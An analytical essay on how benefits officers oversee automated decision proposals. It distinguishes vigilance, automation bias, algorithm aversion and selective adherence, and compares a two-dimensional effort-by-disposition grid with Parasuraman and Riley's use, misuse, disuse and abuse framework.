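A vigilant officer may override the proposal to stop the man's payment because they found the employer's letter, and an averse officer may override it because they dislike computers. Both decisions are right, so this case alone can't show which officer is vigilant. Over many cases, a vigilant officer overrides wrong proposals far more often than correct ones, and the sensitivity measure in signal detection captures this difference. An averse officer also overrides many correct proposals. If the system improves, the vigilant officer should override less often, while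 someone who rejects outputs on principle will override as often as before.

*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, which concerns physical education, notes that people who trust an AI less after it disagrees with them may be adjusting sensibly, resisting an unwelcome opinion, or both. Researchers cannot tell which without knowing whether the person or the AI was right.

The space-capsule experiment shows how distrust can be useful, since the students who lost trust in the aid checked it more. Trust dropped sharply among students who saw the aid fail at the start, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure. Their distrust could easily be mistaken for aversion, but they opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who had not seen it fail. When the aid gave a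 wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier accepted the diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

An officer can also be averse to automation and hard-working. She may read every file closely because she hopes to find the computer's mistakes. This benefits claimants as long as she accepts the proposals in which she finds none. If she overrides those as well, she is only looking for excuses to reject what the computer proposes.

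### Selective adherence

An officer who adheres selectively accepts the system's decisions about some claimants and questions its decisions about others. A vigilant officer also checks some decisions more closely than others, but she chooses which ones based on the system's track record rather than her own beliefs about people.

Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether an officer follows advice selectively, because one who is prejudiced against young men will stop more of their payments with or without a computer. An experiment would need identical files with three versions of the advice: none, a proposal to stop and a proposal to continue. Suppose that without advice she stops the payment in 60 per cent of young men's cases. If a proposal to stop raises this to 90 per cent and a proposal to continue lowers it only to 55, she is following the advice that suits her suspicions. If the rates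 are instead 80 and 30 per cent, she moves halfway towards each proposal and so gives them equal weight. She may still be prejudiced, and the office could find this out by checking whether she stops far fewer pensioners' payments on the same facts. The evidence that officials adhere selectively is weak partly because few experiments have separated selective adherence from prejudice that is present without the advice.

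People can also be watchful in one respect and passive in another even when no stereotype is involved. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no more careful about the system's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as often as people who had only been told about possible failures. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on diagnoses. Still, an officer who once discovered that the system had missed a new baby might reasonably start reading unflagged claims but keep accepting every proposal to stop a payment.

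### Distrust with compliance, and trust without use

In their 2024 guide for public bodies, Zerilli and colleagues report that some officials use an algorithm despite having misgivings about it, while others trust an algorithm but do not use it.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable at predicting behaviour, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, which makes recommendations on prescribing. A doctor who departs from these recommendations may be flagged as an overprescriber, and could damage her reputation or even lose her licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, because the deference comes from institutional incentives. They add that such incentives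 can make people less critical over time, so a doctor who complies reluctantly at first may eventually stop forming her own opinion.

In the opposite case, an officer may think the system is excellent but still work out awards by hand, because she enjoys the arithmetic or because the system takes two minutes to load. Her manager might send her on a course about the benefits of AI, but a faster computer would be more useful, since she already believes in those benefits.

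To find out whether officers accept a system's decisions out of trust or under pressure, an office that tries dropping the written justification for overrides could also ask them anonymously how reliable they think the system is. If mainly the officers who distrust the system start overriding it more, they had been complying under pressure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes a similar approach in its review of earlier studies, classifying their outcomes under scepticism, verification and reliance. A person can be sceptical without verifying, or verify an output and then rely on it with good reason.

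### Effort and disposition as two dimensions

Two officers who accept and reject everything unread belong side by side on a line from passive to active, and at opposite ends of the trust scale. Both placements are correct, because effort and disposition are different qualities. Crossing them gives each officer her own place:

| | Leans towards accepting | No fixed leaning | Leans towards rejecting |
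|---|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | Loafing, complacency, weak automation bias | Arbitrary decisions | Unthinking rejection |
| **High effort** | Strong automation bias | Active vigilance | Aversion that survives a careful reading |

The grid explains why a remedy aimed only at trust can fail. The officer who rejects everything may start accepting everything if the office convinces her that the system is right 95 per cent of the time. Her trust then rises past the level associated with vigilance, and she moves from opposition to loafing while still deciding cases without opening the files.

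*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates some of the same responses in a simulation. Its simulated people can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. It also separately measures what they believe about the AI, what they do, and whether relying on the AI was the right choice. The simulation leaves out unthinking rejection, because anyone who declines the AI's help has to do the task themselves. In a benefits office, however, rejecting a proposal takes one click and the payment continues, so rejecting can take as little effort as accepting.

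The grid puts an officer who rightly skips the £20 cases in the same cell as a lazy one, unless the office measures effort against what each kind of case deserves. Counting clicks would also overstate the effort of the space-capsule students who opened every reading with little thought and absorbed nothing. Selective adherence doesn't fit in any one cell, because the officer moves between cells depending on the claimant. An office would need to place her separately for each kind of case, which takes far more data than most offices have.

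There is also a reasonable case for keeping the single line. It gives researchers the common framework that Zerilli and colleagues wanted, and it shows designers that a cure for one error can cause the other. Adding warnings to every output, for example, may reduce loafing but produce opposition. The line works well when trust determines how much effort people put into checking. In the space-capsule experiment, an early failure lowered trust and increased checking, so one dimension described most of what happened. The fit is poor when effort depends on something else, such as a queue of 200 cases or a required report for every override. The line is a reasonable guide for designing a screen, but an office diagnosing problems in its own oversight needs both dimensions.

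### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

An older division avoids some of these difficulties by including the people who design and buy the system. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the result, without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

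*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Misuse covers both complacency and automation bias, so the term does not distinguish officers who failed to look from those who misjudged what they saw. Disuse covers most of what later researchers called algorithm aversion, but with more emphasis on the machine's faults as the cause. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem was.

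Suppose 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Among 10,000 claims, it flags 90 fraudulent and 495 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. An officer who learns from these false alarms to dismiss flags unread will usually be right, but she will also dismiss all 90 fraudulent claims. A manager who diagnosed this as algorithm aversion might try to raise her trust in the system beyond what its accuracy justifies, when raising the threshold for a flag would give her a better reason to read the flagged files.

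None of the four terms corresponds to active vigilance. Until a failure reveals the misuse, someone who leaves the automation on and checks nothing is classed as using it, just like someone who checks it carefully. The scale from loafing to opposition improves on the older division because it gives overseers something to aim for.

The trust scale, however, has no equivalent of abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley say can promote both misuse and disuse. The Polish ministry's profiling tool is a likely example of abuse. On the trust scale, counsellors who accepted nearly every profile would be close to loafing. Calling this abuse puts the fault with the ministry instead, which could have allowed longer interviews and dropped the written justifications.
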